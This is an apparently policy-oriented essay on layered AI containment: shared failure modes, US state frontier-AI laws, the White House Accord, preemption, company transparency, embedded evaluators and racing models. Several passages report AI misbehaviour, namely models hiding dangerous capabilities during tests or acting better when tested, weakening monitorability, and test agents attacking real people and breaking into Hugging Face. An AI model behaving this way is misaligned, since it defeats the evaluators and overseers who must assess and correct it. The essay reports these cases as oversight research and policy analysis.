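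Later work mostly narrowed Sagan's claim. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a site that kept hiring guards. Infiltrators made the policy backfire. Shirking wasted guards and worsened the infiltration problem. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself but left the site more exposed to one. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argues that an earlier article in the same journal, which Ghaffarzadegan identifies as Sagan's, overstates the dangers of redundancy. Yellman distinguishes failures that cascade between components, such as an engine fire that spreads, from failures with a common external cause, such as the volcanic ash that stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 near Jakarta in 1982.

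A common external cause only makes the layers of a containment program overlap, but a cascade can make one layer undermine the rest. Shirking and overcompensation can do the same, and they are especially plausible in AI containment because its layers are largely organizations that watch each other. Regulators and company staff may leave the checking to each other, and a company might release a riskier model because it expects an outside evaluator to catch any problem.

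### What the five layers have in common

Dung and Mai did not study company rules, laws, treaties or safety culture. Applying their question to all five layers of a containment program therefore means inferring the answer from what those layers depend on, without measured failure rates.

The arithmetic of layering assumes that any one layer could prevent the harm alone. Ghaffarzadegan reports a similar objection to Sagan from George Apostolakis, who doubted that extra guards count as redundancy when a single guard can't necessarily do the whole job. Most layers of a containment program can't do the whole job alone either. A treaty does little unless governments enforce it, and a government can't enforce a limit on dangerous models unless someone can tell which models are dangerous. If five layers each work 80% of the time, the program fails 0.03% of the time when any one layer is enough,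 but 67% of the time when all five are necessary. A real program combines both arrangements, and adding layers helps much less where it only adds another step that has to work.

Commercial pressure is the most obvious common cause of failure. A developer that fears losing to a rival may cut safety research, loosen its own rules and lobby against a law. Its government may share the fear and hesitate to enforce the law or sign a treaty, while employees who own stock have a reason to keep their doubts to themselves. The pressure affects a protest movement less because it has no product to sell, and a fierce race might even bring it more supporters. Commercial pressure therefore probably weakens all five layers without disabling them all at once.

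The layers also depend on the same few companies for information, since legislators, diplomats and the public learn much of what they know about the most advanced models from the firms that build them. Government testing only partly removes this dependence, and it also ties the companies' safeguards to the government's assessment of them. According to a UK government factsheet, the AI Security Institute tests leading models, and developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards. If the institute misses a flaw, both the company's safeguards and the government's assessment may fail to account for it.

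Tests of what models can do are probably the most serious shared dependency. Safety frameworks depend on them, some laws rely on those frameworks, and a treaty that limited dangerous capabilities would need tests too. If a model concealed a dangerous ability during testing, all three layers would fail together, because the company would see no reason to add safeguards, the regulator would find the company in compliance, and treaty inspectors would find no violation.

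People appear to be losing some of their ability to see what models are doing. UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. OpenAI has also reported signs that its models recognize when they are being tested, which could lead them to behave better in tests than elsewhere.

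The institute's findings are about monitoring agents at work, so they bear only indirectly on tests of capability. They are still relevant because when a model does badly on a test, its written reasoning is one of the few places where a tester might learn whether it was trying. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, named three things that safety increasingly depends on: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterward. A model whose behavior people can't interpret would weaken all three, so they are not fully separate barriers. Verma (2026) likewise argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that detection has fallen behind capability and that people can't contain what they can't detect.

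Tests can also cause harm, like Sagan's extra engine. In August, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring the tests as they ran. By October 1, it had resumed most of its testing. The pause was sensible, but everyone who relied on the institute for those tests lost them at the same time.

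Some measures don't depend on capability tests. A limit on advanced chips relies on counting hardware, a court can hold a company liable after an accident whatever the tests found, and an employee can report a problem that no test has revealed. These measures are valuable even if they are no more reliable than the rest. In the model with five layers, suppose the 5% common cause disables only the three that depend on tests, and the other two still fail independently, each 20% of the time. The joint risk then falls from 5% to about 0.2%.

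Regulators could test how independent some of the checks are by giving many models, each with a known hidden capability, to a company's testers, an outside evaluator and the government's own staff. If all three groups missed the capability in the same models much more often than their separate miss rates would predict, the checks would be less independent than they look. The exercises could also show whether the government's staff and the outside evaluator catch anything that the company's testers miss. They could not prove that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

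## How company promises, law and outside audits have strengthened each other

Company rules, statutes and audits share some weaknesses, but they can make each other work better. Once a company has written down which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, a legislature can require it to follow that text, and an auditor can check its conduct against it.

In the best case, each step makes the next one easier. A few developers first adopt a practice voluntarily, which shows that it is affordable and gives others a document to copy. Governments then persuade more companies to promise the same thing. A company that already keeps the promise loses little when a legislature makes it binding, and gains some protection from rivals who might have undercut it. Outside auditors then check companies' conduct against the published rules, and their findings show legislators where the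 rules are too loose. Suleyman seemed to have a similar path in mind in 2023.

Events since then have followed roughly this order.

| Date | Measure | Main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| From September 2023 | Company safety frameworks | Whatever each company chooses | Optional |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Publish a framework, set thresholds for intolerable risk, stop if a model would exceed them | Optional |
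| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Write a framework, assess severe risks, report on each model to the EU's AI Office | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| September 2025, in force January 2026 | California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model | None |
| December 2025, in force January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework and follow it | None |
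| July 2026, in force January 2027 | Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California's | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | Internal controls, a team to check them, a board committee | Outside auditor, hired by December 31, 2026 |

The order in which these measures appeared is weak evidence that they strengthened each other, since governments might have taken the same steps without looking at anyone else's work. The claim depends on whether later measures drew their text, arguments or supporters from earlier ones.

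### From a few companies to a common promise

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind's came out in May 2024, a few days before an AI summit in Seoul. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), leading developers agreed to publish safety frameworks, to define thresholds for risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy models that exceeded those thresholds. According to the Longterm Wiki, sixteen companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East signed, some of them Chinese.

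The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published their first ones that month, and Meta and Amazon referred to the Seoul commitments in theirs. In March, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, up from three at the time of the Seoul summit, and all twelve had signed the commitments. This is good evidence that the common promise spread the practice, because the change came on schedule and the companies gave the promise as a reason. The earlier frameworks probably also helped bring about the promise. They relied mainly on thresholds that trigger precautions, and the Seoul commitments include the same approach. Governments would have found it much harder to get sixteen companies to commit to something nobody had tried.

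Publishing a document is also the easiest part of such a promise to keep, yet several signatories missed the Paris deadline for doing so and faced no penalty. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* describes an earlier promise that was kept less well. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in 2023 to open their models to testing before release, but by late April 2024, according to Politico, three of them had not yet done so.

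### Legislators write the practice into law

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire outside auditors. It did not build on what companies were already doing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

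The California legislature declares in the opening findings of *SB 53* that major developers have already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them report enough to protect the public, so reporting has to be mandatory. The law requires developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them set their own danger thresholds. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

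When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it wrote that the law would formalize what it and other developers already did. Without the law, it said, companies might face growing incentives to cut back their safety programs to compete. Anthropic was arguing that law reinforces company promises, but it also stood to benefit, because a company that already publishes a safety framework gains when its rivals have to do the same.

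In February 2026, Fortune reported an early dispute under SB 53. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had complained that OpenAI released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Such a complaint could have embarrassed the company before SB 53, but under the new law it also alleged a violation of state law, though whether there was a violation depended on how loosely OpenAI had drafted its own rule.

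The European Union's AI Act of 2024 obliges developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how they can do it. A company that refuses to sign the code must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

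That chapter asks for a framework with risk thresholds, much as the Seoul commitments do. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who led a scientific report for the Seoul summit, later chaired one of the groups that drafted the code's safety rules. At the time of the summit, he said in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor that its promises would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". A statute that leaves the details open needs a working practice to fill them in, which the companies had by 2025.

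### States copy each other

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes Newsom's signing statement, in which he presented the law as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal law. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she said it built on California's framework and created a common benchmark for the two states.

Copying California's law made New York's weaker. The version the legislature passed in June would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul and legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language close to California's, and the new text omitted the ban. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law now mainly requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report serious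 incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

A developer that has already published a framework for California can use nearly the same document in New York, so complying with the second law takes little extra work. The second law also adds little protection, because the two laws mostly cover the same companies and the same conduct. New York does get its own enforcement, which could matter if California's attorney general were inactive.

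The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law's other requirements resemble those in California's law. The audit requirement makes more sense now that California's law exists, because an auditor needs a standard to compare the company with, and a published framework that the company must follow by law provides one. If the audits work as intended, they will also make it easier for prosecutors to show that a company has broken its framework.

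No auditor has yet carried out an audit under SB 315, so nobody knows how thorough these audits will be. Even in a thorough compliance audit, a company with a lax framework can pass by following that framework.

### Six companies promise to hire auditors

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

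The Accord has a form of defense in depth with four layers, which Mascellino (2026) lists in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator should assess them again. A committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems found.

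On December 3, the White House published dates for these commitments. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that by December 31, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and it aims to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors will therefore start work before the minimum standards are due, and they have no deadline for finishing.

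The Accord could help the Illinois law by giving companies and auditors a year of practice before the first compulsory audits, though there is little sign so far that anyone designed it to do so. According to Mascellino, the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, although three states had already passed laws on frontier AI. It also leaves open who counts as a competent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this kind of gap a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but the question is reasonable when companies choose their own examiners.

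### Promises in place of law

A voluntary promise can prepare the way for a statute, but opponents can also cite the promise as a reason not to pass it. In August 2025, while California was debating SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom proposing that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The proposal had some merit, since duplicate paperwork does not improve safety, but it would have let a company meet a binding state law by signing an agreement that the state could not enforce.

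The signatories of the Accord describe it differently. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it "a start" and said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Trump called it morally binding and, in Mascellino's account, said that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force. That would make the Accord a step toward law, but if the administration cites it to resist legislation, it will have been a substitute for law, and weaker than the state laws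 already enacted.

Competition can also weaken the promises that laws build on. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had added a similar exception to its framework the year before. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its 2023 promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it didn't make sense for Anthropic alone to keep such commitments while competitors were racing ahead.

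Kaplan cited rivals' speed rather than a rival's looser rules, so this isn't a clear case of one developer copying another's retreat. It does show competitive pressure weakening a framework, and Anthropic had said a law would relieve that pressure. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months and did not prevent the retreat. The law requires a developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and give reasons, but it doesn't stop the developer from lowering its standards. Under the law, rewriting a framework is easier than breaking it. The law may even encourage vague drafting, since specific promises are the easiest to break.

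### The fight over federal preemption

A national law can also override earlier state laws, which lawyers call preemption. This appeals to technology companies because they would face one set of rules instead of fifty, as the trade group CCIA argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The industry's first big attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

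Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the attempts. In December 2025, he used an executive order to have the attorney general set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and to cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC, a privacy group, replied each time that the executive branch has no authority to cancel state law.

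Lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department may have pushed Colorado to replace its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on them. EPIC said the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits can't fully explain the change, because Colorado's own politicians had doubted the act from the start and had already delayed it. The act also dealt with AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, not with the most advanced models.

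The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, led by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered their first draft in June, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill that followed on July 23. The bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Its sponsors want uniform standards instead of a patchwork. In return, the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

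Anthropic had meanwhile been showing congressional offices its own draft bill, which Politico obtained and published on October 16. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

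The federal draft's figures of $1 billion and 50 people mirror California's laws, which is the clearest sign that state legislation has shaped a federal proposal. But the draft would have displaced the state law it borrowed from. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that both the draft and the FRONTIER Act would preempt SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 but leave child-safety laws alone.

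Critics thought the draft gave too little in exchange. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected that evaluators would need no license, so they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that a court would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. He also thought the draft would make it harder than it is now for a court to restrict a dangerous model. Calvin has a stake in this, since an analysis by the California Legislature lists Encode among the sponsors of SB 53. Hashim's own strongest objection is that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, and with state laws gone, only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules later.

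Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape control and AI that automates AI research. A serious argument for making the government prove its case in court is that officials could abuse a power to block models. Hashim thinks Anthropic, which the administration had targeted, wrote the draft with that danger in mind.

An Anthropic spokesperson first defended the proposals as "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, then wrote that the text turned an existing policy paper into legislative language and left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because some of its ideas were too new. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill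 Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and replies that a company shouldn't circulate a bill whose terms would be unacceptable even as a compromise. Cimino also conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. On December 7, chief executive Dario Amodei said he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

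Whether preemption undermines the state laws depends on what replaces them. Suppose the state laws multiply the risk by 0.7 and a federal law alone would multiply it by 0.8. Replacing the state laws with the federal law would then raise the remaining risk by a seventh, even though each reduces risk by itself. If the federal law would instead multiply the risk by 0.6, perhaps because it brought in licensed auditors and better enforcement, the replacement would make people safer. A fair comparison sets the federal law against the state laws that would otherwise be in force over the same period, including the Illinois audits from 2028 and any laws that legislatures would have passed later.

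A federal law can avoid the problem by setting minimum requirements and leaving stricter state laws in place. Trahan called for this kind of preemption on November 19, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors are rewriting it before Democrats take over the House in January so that it protects stronger state rules. Someone would still have to decide which state laws count as stricter. By early December, Congress had passed neither version, and SB 53 remained in force.

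### Which links meet the definition

SB 53 and the company frameworks come closest to reinforcing each other. A framework that nobody can enforce protects people only as long as the company finds it convenient, and a legal duty to follow one's own framework does little if the framework is empty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that frameworks alone would leave 90% of the risk and the law alone would leave 95%. If they didn't affect each other, the two together would leave about 86%. If the threat of penalties made companies keep promises they would otherwise have dropped, the figure might be 75%. The legislature's findings and the wording of the penalty both support this mechanism, but nobody has measured the size of the effect, and it shrinks whenever a company weakens its framework.

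The Seoul commitments reinforced the early frameworks in a weaker sense, by getting more companies to write their own. It is much less certain that those documents changed what the companies did. The EU code probably reinforces the AI Act, because it turns a general duty into steps officials can check, and the Act gives companies a reason to take them.

New York's law mostly overlaps with California's. The Illinois audits should reinforce both the frameworks and the laws that enforce them, but only from 2028 and only if a federal statute doesn't remove the audits first. For now, the White House Accord neither draws on the state laws nor strengthens them. That would change if a legislature gave the Accord's auditors a standard to apply and required them to report what they find.

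## Company secrecy and transparency

Auditors can report only what a company lets them see and publish. Some of a company's reasons for withholding information concern safety, so more openness isn't always better. Whether it helps depends largely on what the company is withholding and from whom.

### Three kinds of secrets

A frontier developer may keep three kinds of information secret. The first is its model weights, which are the numbers that training produces, and security details such as how it guards them. Anyone who steals the weights has the model and can train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The second is its commercial methods, including the training data, training techniques and amount of computing power behind a model. The third is facts about safety, including test results, known weaknesses in the safeguards, and how the company uses models it has not released.

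| Information | Layers that need it hidden | Layers that need it disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and security details | Technical, because theft defeats the safeguards; national, because theft gets around chip controls | None in full, though auditors must be able to test the security |
| Commercial methods | Corporate, because rivals would copy them | Technical and national, where testers and regulators need them to interpret safety evidence |
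| Facts about safety | Corporate, where they would embarrass the company or help its rivals | Technical, national, international and cultural |

Keeping a model's weights secret conflicts little with transparency. Researchers learn a lot from models that anyone can download, but a company can also let them study a model on its own machines. Releasing the weights doesn't make a company open about anything else. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three influential developers that release their weights, an average of only 30 points out of 100 for transparency.

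Secrecy and transparency conflict when outsiders can't judge a safety question without knowing a commercial method. For example, governments have good reason to ask how much AI is speeding up a developer's own research, since faster progress leaves less time to prepare safeguards. But the evidence includes the developer's internal tests and its use of computing power, which its rivals would also like to see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors and some of it is commercially sensitive.

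### What companies publish

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have used the Foundation Model Transparency Index to measure companies' openness. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people build other products on. The index's 100 indicators cover the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its use and effects after release. A company scores a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

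| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports the companies wrote for the index | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, the researchers' own searches for the other six | 40.69 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 is fair evidence that outside pressure can make companies more open. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), researchers asked 19 developers for reports, and 14 sent them. In these reports, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to these disclosures.

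The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) updated its indicators, made several of them stricter and scored a different group of companies. Stanford HAI reports that Meta dropped from 60 to 31, but the scores alone don't show how much of that drop came from Meta's conduct and how much from the stricter criteria. Anthropic lost five points, Google six and OpenAI fourteen. Some of the decline is certainly real. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

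Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and the use and effects of their models. They were more willing to publish tests of their models' capabilities and risks, but they often described the methods too briefly for others to repeat them, and only some gave outside evaluators access before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders can't tell how much memorized answers raised the scores. The index also concentrates on each company's flagship model, so it is a poor guide to models used only internally.

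IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM isn't racing to train the most capable models and has less to lose by disclosing. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to earn a high one. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than those that didn't, but this may only be because more open companies were more willing to sign.

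California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose some information but lets them redact what is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. The exemptions for cybersecurity and public safety mostly cover things that should stay secret. The trade-secret exemption is a bigger problem because it also covers commercial methods that readers would need to know to judge a safety claim, and no official has to approve a redaction before the company publishes.

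For models in internal use, the law instead has large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use, and the state keeps the summaries out of its public records. Officials can therefore learn things that rivals can't, but the officials depend on the company's own account.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing finished models could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems scheme against the people who control them, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures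 as much as on the model. An evaluator has to be inside the company to see whether its monitoring covers every internal use.

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to give evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Both companies then made agreements, but the terms were quite different.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
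|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks | Four months |
| Access | Like an employee's | Selected models, tests and records | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can ask for removal of any non-public information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Other terms on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | No results on internal-only models | Apollo may explain the limits on its work |

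*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees received equipment and workspace at Anthropic. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stresses that Anthropic can't veto their published conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI announced its agreements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides Apollo and METR, it chose Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the broadest of the published plans. Six people will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control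 and whether anyone would notice if the models did so.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms on which Transluce will assess OpenAI's models. Transluce will be able to read the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can ask for more access and will report publicly what OpenAI refuses. It takes no payment, but OpenAI has to approve its staff, and Transluce writes that the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which outsiders can't study in any other way. If it finds a danger in one, the unredacted report will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

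Safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new safety program falls far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the program doesn't meet Altman's pledge but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it. OpenAI's agreements are pilots, and Transluce expects a more complete assessment in early 2027.

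Anthropic's written terms are better, but METR's first big report from inside the company was heavily redacted. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks from August 12 studying how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

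METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions about risk and disclose which findings depended on redacted evidence. METR began the work two months before Anthropic announced its terms for embedded evaluators, so the assessment doesn't cleanly test the promise to keep redactions narrow. But even redactions with a narrow purpose can remove most of the evidence if that evidence consists of commercial secrets.

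The redactions matter more because, according to METR, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even for the benchmark scores that METR did discuss, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how the analysts handled the data. Another researcher might have reached a different conclusion from the same documents, but readers can't check this without seeing the redacted material.

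Confidential access has nevertheless given the public information it would otherwise have lacked. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

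### How openness can make a race more dangerous

Anthropic described its redactions to METR as removing information that could accelerate other developers. Withholding that information serves Anthropic's commercial interest, but there is also a safety argument for it, since a faster race may leave everyone with fewer precautions. A related worry is that merely knowing how well a rival is doing can make a developer more reckless.

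*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts this worry into a simple model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and an upper limit, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is one minus the winner's safety level, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

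Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity between the two teams. If enmity is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, and neither knows any capability, including its own, each expects to win half the time. A team that lowers its safety level by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now one point less likely to avoid disaster, a loss of half a point. At full safety, the gain and the loss cancel out. At any lower level, winning is worth less, so the loss is greater than the gain. Both teams therefore take full precautions, and the chance of disaster is zero.

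If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, it does best by setting its safety level at half its capability. A weak team takes more risk because it is unlikely to win otherwise, while a strong team can be more careful and still be likely to win. The stronger team always wins. The higher of two random capabilities averages 4/3, so the winner's safety level averages 2/3, which leaves a one-in-three chance of disaster.

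If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the risk of disaster depends only on the gap between them. The weaker team would give up all its precautions to catch up, because it considers losing as bad as a disaster. To stay ahead, the leader has to keep its safety level no higher than its lead. A lead of 1 or more allows full precautions, but a lead of 0.1 means a 90% chance of disaster. Over all possible pairs of capabilities, the chance of disaster averages 5/12, about 42%.

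Openness can make a close race more dangerous and a lopsided one safer. If the teams' capabilities are 1.8 and 1.7, the chance of disaster is 10% when each team knows only its own capability and 90% when each knows both. If they are 1.2 and 0.1, the chance falls from 40% to zero, because the leader learns that it is far enough ahead to be careful. Openness does more harm than good on average here because close races are common and extremely dangerous.

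The result also depends on how hostile the teams are and how much capability matters. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Highest possible capability | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

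In the last row, capability counts for less, so a team can gain more by cutting corners, and publishing everyone's capability reduces the danger. Complete ignorance is the safest condition in all three rows, but companies that constantly test their own models can't choose it. They can only choose whether to share the results with their rivals.

### When luck matters

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck, so a small lead only improves a state's odds. The paper calls a race decisive if a small lead makes victory very likely. As decisiveness rises without limit, its model approaches the earlier one.

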